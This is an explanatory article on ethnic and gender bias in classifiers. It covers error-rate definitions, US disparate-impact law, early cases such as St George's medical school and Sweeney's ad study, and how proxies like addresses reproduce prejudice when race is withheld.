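# Early warnings about ethnic and gender bias in black-box machine learning, and how they fared in later deployments

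## What is a black-box classifier, and what does it mean to call one biased?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who will probably default, employers use them to decide whom to interview, and courts, hospitals, police forces and welfare agencies use them for similar decisions. Most of these programs compute a score for each person and compare it with a cut-off. In machine learning, a computer derives the scoring rule from records of past cases. From the 1970s onward, critics of statistical scoring warned that such rules would treat ethnic groups and the sexes unequally, even where the program never received anyone's race or sex, and that the workings would be too obscure for anyone to find out why. Whether they were right depends partly on what "black box" and "bias" mean, and people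 use both terms in several senses.

### How a classifier gets its rule

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. Its records of past loans become the training data. Each record holds some facts *x* that the bank knew when the borrower applied (income, debts, years in the current job) and a label *y*, which is the outcome the bank later recorded (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). A training algorithm then searches for a scoring rule *r* that turns the facts into a number *r*(*x*) as close as possible to the label. In least squares, one of the oldest methods, the algorithm picks the rule that minimizes the sum of (*r*(*x*) − *y*)² over all past borrowers.

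The ideal score, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains, is the share of people with a given combination of facts who turn out to have the outcome. A bank with unlimited records could look this up, but no bank has them. Twenty yes-or-no facts already make more than a million combinations, and most of them will match no past borrower. So the algorithm has to estimate the missing scores from similar cases, and the bank has to trust that the next applicant will behave like the people she resembles on paper. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, call this a leap of faith and point out that insurers and lenders were making it long before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence.

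To turn a score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, the score at which the answer changes from yes to no. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best threshold is one half, which means refusing anyone more likely than not to default. In lending, the costs are rarely equal. Suppose a default costs the bank five times what it earns on a good loan. Then lending to someone whose chance of default is *r* loses money on average whenever 5*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, or *r* is above one sixth. The training data don't determine the threshold, so someone at the bank chooses it after deciding which mistakes matter and how much.

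Scores don't have to come from data either. *Classification* gives the example of the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, with 30 as a possible threshold for predicting diabetes. Anyone can check the formula, but it systematically runs too high for tall people, so its errors fall on them more than on others. If two people have the same proportions and one is 10% taller, the taller one weighs about 33% more, because weight grows with the cube of height. The formula divides only by the square, so the taller person's index is 10% higher. If the shorter person's index is 28, the taller person's is 30.8, which is over the threshold.

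### How far a person can follow the rule

Some classifiers are much easier for a person to follow than others. A hand-written points table is among the easiest. A lender might give 3 points for five years in the same job and 2 for owning a home, subtract 4 for a missed payment in the past year, and lend to anyone with 3 or more. A homeowner with five years in the same job and one missed payment in the past year scores 1, so the lender refuses her. She can check the sum herself and see that without the missed payment she would have scored 5 and got the loan.

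A decision tree is a branching series of questions that an algorithm has usually derived from data. Did the applicant miss a payment last year? If she did, is her income above $60,000? If she didn't, has she been in her job for two years? A tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but each applicant follows only one path, and someone can read that path out to her. Developers often average the results of several hundred trees to get better predictions, and this advantage is then mostly lost.

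A neural network takes the facts as numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve. It repeats this in successive layers. Training adjusts the weights. Even a small network, with 50 inputs and two layers of 100 units, has 15,301 adjustable numbers, and large language models have billions. Anyone with a copy of the network can see every weight and repeat the arithmetic to get the same score, but no single weight stands for "missed payment". The effect of a missed payment runs through thousands of weights and depends on everything else in the file, so reading the numbers doesn't yield a reason like those the points table gives.

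### Three things people mean by "black box"

"Black box" doesn't only mean "neural network". People use the phrase for at least three different situations, and what helps in one may do nothing in another.

Some scoring tools are black boxes because the companies that sell them keep the formulas secret, sometimes even from the public agencies that buy them. Barocas and colleagues describe an "opaque marketplace of software vendors" that supplies police forces, courts, schools and social services. They add that much of what these vendors sell as artificial intelligence consists of statistical methods that have hardly changed in decades. A secret system may therefore be very simple, such as a table of points that a clerk could add up in a minute.

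Other systems are black boxes because they are too complex for people to follow. Publishing every weight of a neural network removes the secrecy but does little to show how the network reaches its decisions.

Sometimes the staff understand the rule, but a rejected applicant gets a form letter with no reasons in it, so the system is a black box to her. Hiring software can be opaque in all of these ways. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screening can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Such an employer could not give applicants honest reasons even if it wanted to.

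### One hundred loan applicants

Making precise claims about bias requires counting mistakes. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a bank scores 100 applicants, 50 each from groups A and B, then lends to all of them regardless of score and waits to see who repays.

| What happened, and what the classifier recommended | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid; recommended approval | 36 | 28 | 64 |
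| Repaid; recommended refusal (false positive) | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Defaulted; recommended refusal | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Defaulted; recommended approval (false negative) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

This classifier predicts default, so a "positive" result counts against the applicant. A false positive is someone the classifier predicts will default but who repays. There are 16 of these among the 80 people who repaid, so the false positive rate is 16/80, or 20%. A false negative is someone the classifier predicts will repay but who defaults. There are 5 of these among the 20 defaulters, so the false negative rate is 5/20, or 25%. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 20 defaulters in 100, or 20%.

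These three numbers determine the overall error. The classifier is wrong about a fifth of the 80% who repay and a quarter of the 20% who default, which comes to 16% + 5% = 21%, so it is right 79% of the time. A program that approved everybody would be right 80% of the time. High accuracy is easy to achieve when the outcome is rare, which is one reason researchers who study bias look at the two error rates separately. The size of an error rate also depends on its denominator. Only 20% of the people who repaid were false positives, but out of every 100 applicants the classifier would have refused 31, and 16 of those (more than half) were good customers.

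### Four things people mean by "biased"

Race and sex are protected attributes, which are traits the law forbids discriminating on. Religion and disability are also protected in the United States. Calling a classifier biased with respect to such an attribute can mean at least four different things.

People who call a classifier biased might mean that it treats similar people differently. For example, a bank's classifier might approve a man for a loan and refuse a woman whose file matches his in everything relevant to repayment. This complaint is about the two individual decisions, not group statistics. A tester can check for this bias by changing only the sex on a file and running the classifier again. A classifier that never receives anyone's sex will pass automatically, but other facts in the file, such as an address or shopping history, can be proxies, meaning that they carry information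 about the missing attribute.

People who call a classifier biased may instead be comparing how often each group gets the favourable decision. In the table, the classifier recommends approval for 39 of the 50 people in group A (78%) and 30 of the 50 in group B (60%). Calculating these rates requires knowing each person's group and decision, but not whether they repaid, so an outsider can often do it early and with little data.

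Comparing error rates gives a different result for the same people. In each group 40 people repaid, so the base rates are equal, but the false positive rate is 4/40, or 10%, in group A and 12/40, or 30%, in group B. A reliable borrower is therefore three times as likely to be refused in group B. The false negative rate is 30% in group A and 20% in group B, which means that group A's defaulters are approved more often. Both gaps favour group A. These rates are harder to measure in practice, because a real bank does not lend to everyone as an experiment and so seldom learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Measures of this kind also conflict with one another. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, notes that equal false positive rates and calibration (a given score meaning the same risk in every group) usually cannot both hold.

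The last kind of bias is the copying of past prejudice, which the table may not show because every count above treats the recorded label as the truth. Suppose the bank had trained its classifier on its loan officers' past decisions instead of on who repaid, and those officers had habitually turned away sound applicants from group B. A classifier that imitated the officers perfectly would have false positive and false negative rates of zero in both groups, measured against those decisions, but it would reject the same sound applicants they did. To discover this, an investigator has to find out where the labels came from, because more calculations on the same records won't reveal it.

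A classifier can be biased in one of these ways and not in another. If the bank approved 69 of every 100 applicants at random, both groups would in the long run have the same approval rate and the same error rates, but the bank would often treat identical applicants differently.

### What US law counts as discrimination

American law addresses bias through two doctrines that predate machine learning in hiring. One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, even if that attribute isn't the only reason. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, says in NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivates it "in whole or in part". A hiring program that subtracted points for being a woman would be a very clear case of disparate treatment.

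Disparate impact means that a rule that appears neutral harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991, according to the human-resources association SHRM. In an example from the law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026), a requirement that employees be able to lift 100 pounds may exclude far more women than men, and it is lawful only if the business needs it. The doctrine has been so important for classifiers because it doesn't require intent. A program has no intentions, and its developers may not have meant to discriminate.

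Under the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines from 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule covers employment, so suppose the 100 people in the table had applied for jobs and "approval" meant an interview. Group B's rate is 60% and group A's is 78%. The ratio is about 77%, just below the threshold.

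The employer could dispute that result, because under the guidelines a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. With 50 people in each group, a screen that favoured neither would still produce a gap at least this wide roughly one time in twenty. Conversely, smaller gaps can count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". If a large company selected 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 90%, but chance could not plausibly explain the difference. An employer whose procedure does have an adverse impact can defend it by showing that it is valid, for instance that it predicts important elements of job performance. Under the guidelines, if two procedures serve the purpose about equally well, the employer should use the one with the lesser impact.

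The four-fifths rule's standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the commission's reading of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Other agencies can keep applying the guidelines, according to the commission's abstract of the plan, which the National Law Review quotes. Disparate impact remains in the statute. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases.

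## Who gave the early warnings, and what exactly did they predict?

The first warnings concerned consumer credit. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) reports that some American retailers and lenders began giving applicants points for their occupation, income, marital status, neighbourhood and race in the 1930s. From the late 1950s Fair Isaac, the company that now produces the FICO score, sold lenders points tables that it had derived statistically from those lenders' past loans. Fair Isaac's president told Congress that lenders were using scores in 20 to 30% of credit decisions by the end of the 1970s.

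Some of these tables openly penalized applicants for their race. In *What Lenders See*, a history of Fair Isaac, Poon (2012) describes a guide tried out by the lender Household Finance that gave white applicants seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four and Black applicants none. Household said it had dropped the guide in 1970. In 1974 Congress barred lenders from considering sex and marital status, and in 1976 it extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and other traits.

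### Correlation and explanation in credit scoring

A lender could obey the ban and still score people on almost anything else. The marketing scholar Noel Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, argued that a points system may be objective and still let creditors discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. He developed the argument in 1982, when he attacked what he called "brute-force empiricism". As Marron (2006) explains in *'Lending by numbers'*, Capon wanted lenders to use only facts that help explain why people repay, not facts that merely correlate with repayment. He thought that judging people by correlation alone went against traditions of individual responsibility and due process.

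Income passes Capon's test because someone who earns too little can't make the payments, but the first letter of a surname fails it. Sovern's *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?* quotes a 1982 article reporting that at least one lender's system used that letter. If people whose surnames began with a certain letter had defaulted slightly more often in the lender's records, a new applicant with that initial would lose points and could do nothing to regain them. Surnames also differ between ethnic groups, so the letter may have been a proxy for a trait that Congress had just barred lenders from using.

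Many predictors are harder to classify than these. Homeowners may repay more reliably because they have assets, because they move less, or for some reason nobody has identified. Bill Fair, the president of Fair Isaac, rejected the distinction. He argued that any fact that improved the prediction belonged in the score, because leaving it out meant more loans to people who would default and more refusals of people who would repay. He told a Senate subcommittee that this applied even to race. If Congress wanted more women or Black people to get credit, he said, it should name a figure and lenders would comply. Pete McCorkell, a later Fair Isaac representative, argued that some groups are refused more often because income, property, education and employment are unevenly distributed, which he considered a political question, not a technical one. Capon and Fair disagreed about whether an accurate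 prediction justifies refusing someone, and more repayment data would not have settled that.

Around 1970 an executive at Household said he had a feeling that a Black man would not pay as well as a white man who was otherwise the same. Earl Isaac, Fair Isaac's other founder, had his team build two scorecards from Household's records, one with race and one without. The results were identical. Robert Sanderson, who worked on the project, told Poon that race predicted repayment if a lender knew nothing else about the applicant, but added almost nothing to the rest of the file. The executive was therefore wrong about Household's customers, but the experiment also implied that removing race from the scorecard would change almost nobody's result.

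Even the favorable result is limited, because the records covered only people Household had agreed to lend to. If its staff had approved only the safest Black applicants, those borrowers would have repaid as well as white borrowers, regardless of whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Early evidence also suggested that scores work better for some people than for others. In a study for the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which reported in 1972, Ronda Paul of Purdue University tried to build a scoring system for low-income consumers and could not get it to predict repayment. She concluded that the standard application form asked for information useful for judging affluent customers, much of which was irrelevant for poor ones. Her study was about income, not race or sex, but it showed how a form designed around one kind of customer could fail with another.

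### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wanted to spend less time reading applications and hoped to make decisions more consistent. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his fellow assessors chose people for interview and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 the school had the program and the selection panel grade the applicants, and the two agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

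The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, on paper, and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, and classed each person as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

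*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 medical-journal editorial, reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500.) If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers.

The 90–95% agreement measured only how well the program imitated the panel, though it had looked like proof that the program worked. It was also too coarse to reveal the problem. Sixty people are only 3% of 2,000, so a program without the penalties might have matched the panel almost as well.

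Some staff became concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, and an internal review found that names and birthplaces affected the score. Franglen assured the reviewers that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The commission could have served a formal notice on the school but chose not to.

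Its main criticism of the staff was that many had no idea what the program contained, and those who did know had failed to report the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program does, and that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage. It also called for a question about racial origin on the application form, because without that information nobody could compare the applicants with the people who got in.

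Franglen wrote the St George's program by hand, adjusting it until its gradings matched the panel's. The case often appears in histories of machine learning. It anticipates machine learning by showing what happens when someone fits a program to biased decisions, but it is not an example of machine learning itself.

The program was also simple enough to follow, so it was not a black box in that sense. The commission could see the penalties for names and for sex in it, which gave firmer evidence than the commission could easily have got from a panel of doctors. Other London schools may have been worse. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. *A Blot on the Profession* called this "more worrying than reassuring", although it noted that such percentages mean little unless we know who applied.

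### Friedman and Nissenbaum's three kinds of bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave a general account of cases like these. They called a system biased if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. A credit program that marks down people with ethnic surnames is biased in this sense, because a surname has no relevance to credit. Marking down people who have repeatedly failed to pay is also systematic, but it is not unfair.

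They then sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions and enters the system when someone designs it. St George's fits this description. Their own example was an imaginary loan-advice program that counts an address in a poor or high-crime neighbourhood against the applicant. The program can do this without any information about race, and its designer may not notice that the rule repeats an old prejudice.

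Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn a human judgement into something a computer can calculate. In airline reservation systems, for example, a screen could show only a few flights at once, and travel agents mostly booked from the first screen, so an airline lost business if the sorting rule pushed its flights onto later screens.

Emergent bias appears only after people start using a system, typically because the users or their society have changed. For example, the program that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals dates from the early 1950s, when very few graduates were women. Decades later, many graduates were married to each other and wanted jobs in the same city, which the original design did not allow for.

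The distinction matters because each kind of bias has to be looked for in a different way. An auditor looking for preexisting bias has to ask where the rules or labels came from. A developer can't find emergent bias by testing a system before release, because the bias doesn't exist yet. Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing mostly about programs whose rules people had written, but their definitions don't depend on that.

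### Police records and online advertisements

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt also described a problem, which he called a ratchet, that arises when a system produces its own future data. His book *Against Prediction* (2007) is about criminal profiling and the statistical tools that parole boards had used since the 1930s.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A makes up 80% of drivers and group B 20%, and that 6% of A's drivers and 8% of B's are carrying something illegal. B then accounts for 25% of all offenders. In the first year the police search drivers at random, and 25% of the people they arrest belong to B. In the second year they divide their searches in proportion to the previous year's arrests, so B gets 25% of the searches, and its share of arrests rises to 31%. If they keep doing this, B's share of arrests reaches 37% in the third year, 44% in the fourth and 51% in the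 fifth, although its share of offenders remains 25%.

This escalation happens only if the groups really do offend at different rates at the start. If both groups offended at the same rate, B's share of arrests would match its share of searches, so the police would not discover their mistake. If they began by aiming 40% of searches at B, 40% of arrests would come from B every year, and the records would seem to justify the policy.

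Harcourt also objected that profiling might not reduce crime. If members of the group that police watch more closely are less easily deterred than everyone else, the extra searches prevent few offences there, while people outside the group notice that police are watching them less and offend more. Unlike the ratchet, this effect depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, and reliable measurements of that are scarce.

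In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney tested a working commercial system by searching for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's ads. Many of the names brought up ads from a company selling public records. Some of these ads were neutral, and others suggested that the person had an arrest record. On one site, 81–86% of searches for first names given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn and Darnell, brought up ads suggesting an arrest, compared with 23–29% for names such as Geoffrey and Jill. The gap was much smaller on the other site, which showed more of these ads, but a Black-associated name was still 25% more likely to get one suggesting an arrest. The wording did not depend on whether the person had been arrested.

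Sweeney could not tell from outside why this happened. The advertiser might have chosen different wording for different names, although it denied this. Google's software also learned which version of an advertisement people clicked on and showed that version more often, so it might have learned the public's prejudices. In that case, the bias could have arisen without either company intending it, and each biased click would have made the next biased advertisement more likely.

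### The mortgage applicant

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, describe the best-known scenario combining these problems in *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014), a handbook chapter that had circulated since 2011. The chapter is mostly about whether machines could have moral status and how to make very intelligent ones safe, but it opens with a bank that uses machine learning "in the near future" to recommend mortgage applications for approval.

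A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, and says this was part of why it adopted the system. Yet the approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily.

Someone then submits the applications of ten real people whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified. The algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. The test needs real people because changing only the race on a file can't expose a program that never receives it. Even with ten people, chance is an unlikely explanation. If five were white and five Black, a program that picked five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of choosing exactly the white ones. The judges may still have missed something relevant to repayment, so the test shows that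 the algorithm separates the groups, but not whether the separation is justified.

The algorithm turns out to have been using address information that shows which applicants were born in, or had previously lived in, very poor areas. This explains why Black applicants do worse, but not why their approval rate keeps falling, because a fixed penalty for certain addresses would produce a steady gap. Something else would have to change for the rate to keep falling. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not say what, but the bank might be repeatedly retraining the algorithm on its own decisions, or more applicants might be coming from those areas.

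In their account, whether anyone discovers that the algorithm uses addresses depends on its type. With a decision tree, or a Bayesian network (a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities), an auditor who inspects the program may discover it. With a complicated neural network, or a program produced by repeated mutation and selection, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the algorithm is judging people by race. Discovering the bias isn't certain even with a decision tree, because an auditor who sees that the bank uses addresses still has to know, or find out, who lives where.

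Finally, they ask whether the programmers or the users should take the blame when such a system fails. They suspect that officials would welcome the confusion. An employee who wrongly overrides the program will have to answer for it personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine. So staff may not override the program even when they have the power to.

The scenario is invented and not based on data. The paper says that something like it "might be transpiring even as we write", which was a reasonable guess, since American mortgage lenders had been adopting credit scores since 1995. The scenario is useful because nearly every step is specific enough to check.

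### The six predictions

Together, these works make six claims that later evidence could support or contradict. Investigators had already thoroughly documented the copying of past bias. The other five claims were forecasts, some with a little evidence behind them.

1. Blinding fails. A classifier that never receives race or sex will still disadvantage some groups, because permitted facts such as addresses act as proxies. Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrated this with their loan adviser and Bostrom and Yudkowsky with their mortgage program. Both examples were imaginary, so this was a forecast, although Fair Isaac's two scorecards had pointed the same way. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) and Barocas and Selbst (2016) worked out the mechanism in more detail.

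2. Past bias is copied. A program fitted to prejudiced decisions will repeat them. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave the general argument, but the Commission for Racial Equality had already found it happening at St George's, in a program that a person wrote. Extending the claim to programs that learn their own rules was a forecast.

3. Accuracy is unequal. A system will make more mistakes about people unlike those its designers had in mind. Paul reported this for poor borrowers in the early 1970s, and it follows from Friedman and Nissenbaum's account of emergent bias. As a claim about race and sex it was a forecast, and of the six it had the least explicit support in these works.

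4. Opacity hides the cause. People will be able to see that a system treats groups differently without being able to find out why. Capon had complained of scores built on correlations that explained nothing, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky forecast that neural networks would make the problem much worse. Sweeney then reported a real case, although hers was opaque mainly because the companies kept their systems private. St George's is a counterexample, since there the commission could read the program.

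5. Responsibility is lost. Staff will defer to the program, and nobody will answer for its mistakes. This was Bostrom and Yudkowsky's forecast. The staff at St George's had behaved in much this way for several years, but in the end the commission held the school responsible.

6. Bias feeds itself. A system's decisions will shape the data from which it or its successors learn, so that an initial disparity persists or grows. Harcourt derived this from a model of policing, and Sweeney offered it as one possible explanation for the advertisements. Neither had followed a learning system over time to watch it happen.

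## How can a classifier that is never told race or sex treat groups differently?

A bank that withholds race from its program removes only one column of its records. Any of the other columns, or the past outcomes that the program has to predict, may still differ between groups. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines each step of building such a program to find where it can pick up these differences. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which the two prepared for the EEOC, makes the same argument with examples from hiring. Barocas and Selbst were mainly concerned with unintended discrimination.

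### Choosing what to predict

An employer that wants software to find "good" employees must first choose something measurable to stand for "good", such as monthly sales, years in the job or managers' ratings. Reasonable people will choose differently, and the choice can put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose women at a company sell as much per month as men but leave sooner, because the company has no part-time posts. A program that predicts monthly sales will rank women and men equally, but one that predicts years of service will rank women lower if anything in their files correlates with sex.

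If developers choose the wrong outcome to predict, every prediction is distorted, however good the rest of the data. Barocas and colleagues compare predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial with predicting whether they will commit another crime. American courts know exactly who failed to appear, but not who committed another crime, so developers use arrests instead, which also depend on whom the police watch. Sales figures can be biased too, even though they look more objective than a manager's opinion, because customers may be more willing to buy from some salespeople than from others. The best-known example is a hospital program that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

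### Prejudiced labels and the two districts

The labels may also record someone's prejudice, as they in effect did at St George's. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A program trained on those decisions can learn to reject such graduates too. If managers have underrated disabled staff, a program trained on their ratings will treat the ratings as correct, because it has nothing to compare them with.

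An example with invented numbers shows how such a prejudice survives when the program never receives the protected attribute. Groups A and B each have 500 loan applicants, all equally qualified. In the past, the bank's officers approved 70% of A and 50% of B, regardless of where people lived. Most of group B lives in district X.

| | Group A | Group B | Past approvals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
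| District X | 100 | 400 | 70 + 200 = 270 of 500 | 0.54 |
| Elsewhere | 400 | 100 | 280 + 50 = 330 of 500 | 0.66 |

The bank trains a model on those decisions, using only the district as input. With a threshold of 0.6, the model approves everyone outside X and nobody inside it. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, which widens the officers' 20-point gap to 60 points.

The model's scores differ less between the groups than the officers' decisions did. Group A's average score is 0.636 and group B's is 0.564, so if the bank approved applicants at random with these probabilities, the gap in approval rates would be about 7 points. The threshold widens the gap because it turns a modest difference between districts into approval for everyone in a district that scores above it and no one in a district that scores below it. At a threshold of 0.5 the model would approve everyone,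 and at 0.7 nobody, so there would be no gap in either case.

A tester who compared two people from the same district would find no difference in treatment. The 100 members of group A who live in X lose their loans too. The district matters only because the labels were prejudiced. If the bank had lent to all 1,000 people and trained the model on who repaid, the two equally qualified groups would have repaid at the same rate, so both districts would have had the same score.

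Telling the bank's model who belonged to which group would not have made approvals more equal. The scores would have been 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, and the model would have approved all of A and none of B. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, prove a general version of this. Suppose a model's scores match the real rates in both groups. If every score above the threshold is at least as common in one group, and every score below it is at least as common in the other, then the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in the data. Withholding the protected attribute does not guarantee equal treatment, but on several datasets they found that models without it were almost as accurate and treated the groups more equally.

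### Measuring redlining

Lenders practise redlining when they refuse whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) formalised the problem and showed that deleting the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone can combine the remaining data with outside knowledge. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) extended the theory.

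They describe decisions as rules of the form "if these facts hold, then this result". A rule's confidence is the share of matching cases that have the result. To measure what a protected attribute adds, they divide one confidence by another:

extended lift = confidence(context and group → refusal) ÷ confidence(context → refusal)

In one illustration, 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of Black people there do. The extended lift is the ratio of these rates, 0.75/0.25, or 3. An analyst sets a threshold and flags any rule whose lift reaches it.

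Now suppose that the records omit race but show that 95% of people in one neighbourhood, 10451, get a bad rating. This rule alone can't be shown to be about race, but an analyst may know from the census that 80% of the people there are Black. Of every 100 residents, 80 are Black and only five don't get a bad rating. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents, or 93.75%, get a bad rating. Compared with 25% for the city, this is a lift of at least 3.75. The calculation assumes that credit applicants have roughly the same racial makeup as the neighbourhood's residents.

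This lift compares Black residents of one neighbourhood with the whole city. To reach a conclusion about all Black New Yorkers, the analyst also needs to know how many of them live in 10451. Write *γ* for the share of the neighbourhood that the lender refuses, *β*₂ for the share of the neighbourhood that belongs to the group, and *β*₁ for the share of the group that lives in the neighbourhood. The refusal rate for the whole group is then at least

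(*β*₁/*β*₂) × (*β*₂ + *γ* − 1).

The second bracket is the smallest possible share of residents who both belong to the group and were refused. Dividing by *β*₂ turns it into a share of the group's local members, and multiplying by *β*₁ allows for the members who live elsewhere.

In the two-district example, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are both 0.8 and *γ* is 1, so group B's refusal rate is at least 80%, and here it is exactly 80%. The model refuses 50% of all applicants, so the lift is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6. Under the loan officers it was 50% divided by 40%, or 1.25. An outsider with a list of refusals by district and a census could work this out without knowing any applicant's group.

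Ruggieri and colleagues tested the formula on a public file of 1,000 German bank customers. They hid the protected attributes and looked at people with a troubled credit history, small savings and a few other shared traits. Only 2.7% of these people had a bad rating, but among those aged about 30 or under it was 16.7%. The researchers then supplied the outside knowledge that 95% of these younger customers were women who weren't single, and that at least 70% of such women were in the younger set. With this, the formula gave a lift of at least 3.19 for the women, and the true figure was 3.37. If the analyst had known only that at least 90% of the younger customers were women who weren't single, the guaranteed lift would have fallen to 1.93, so the method needs good background data.

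A high lift doesn't prove wrongdoing. People in 10451 may have lower incomes, and the ratio doesn't show whether the lender had a good reason. It can also rest on very few people. One rule in the German file has a lift of 9 because, of 18 customers with large savings and one to four years in their jobs, only two had bad ratings, and both were over 52. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance, which help to filter out such flukes.

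### Small groups and coarse facts

A model can serve a small group badly even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Suppose that among a lender's past borrowers with no credit history, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. Half of those in group A repaid. In group B, where many had recently immigrated and had never borrowed in the country, 90% repaid. The model isn't told which group each person belongs to, so it must give all these people the same score. Least squares gives the average, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54.

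That score is wrong by 0.04 for group A and by 0.36 for group B. Each group's error equals the difference between the groups' repayment rates multiplied by the other group's share of the data, so the smaller group always gets the larger error. A lender that requires a 60% chance of repayment would reject these group B applicants, even though 90% of them would have repaid.

This happens only when the same fact means different things in the two groups. If the two groups had repaid at the same rate, the score would still have been right on average, even if group B had been tiny. Barocas and colleagues give an example in which the meaning reverses. Internet companies have tried to block fake accounts by looking for unusual names. A rare name is suspicious in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but a common name is more suspicious in a culture where many names are unique.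 If "rare means fake" is right for 90% of accounts in a majority of 900 and for 10% in a minority of 100, it is right 82% of the time overall, and a developer who checks only the overall figure may not notice that it is wrong for most of the minority.

Giving the model each person's group, or fitting a separate model for each group, would remove this error but leave a smaller one. A share estimated from 900 records has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a share estimated from 100. A flexible model may therefore fit noise in the minority's records as if it were a pattern.

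Unrepresentative samples make these problems worse. An employer that used to reject qualified members of a group, or never recruited where they lived, will have fewer of them in its records than in the labour market it hires from. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm whose few successful older employees have different credentials from its many successful younger ones. A program trained on that firm's records will mostly learn to look for the younger employees' credentials.

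Coarse features cause a different problem, which more records of the same kind won't fix. Employers give great weight to the reputation of applicants' universities, though it may be weak evidence of whether they can do the job. Suppose there are 100 able applicants in each of two groups, and 40 from one and 10 from the other attended a famous university. An employer that interviews only those graduates overlooks 60% of the able people in the first group and 90% in the second. To find them, it would need more detailed information, such as work samples, which cost money to collect, while the university's name is free. According to Barocas and Selbst, some companies had already used new sources of data to find skilled people whom others missed, and this made their clients' workforces more diverse.

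### Accurate proxies and deliberate masking

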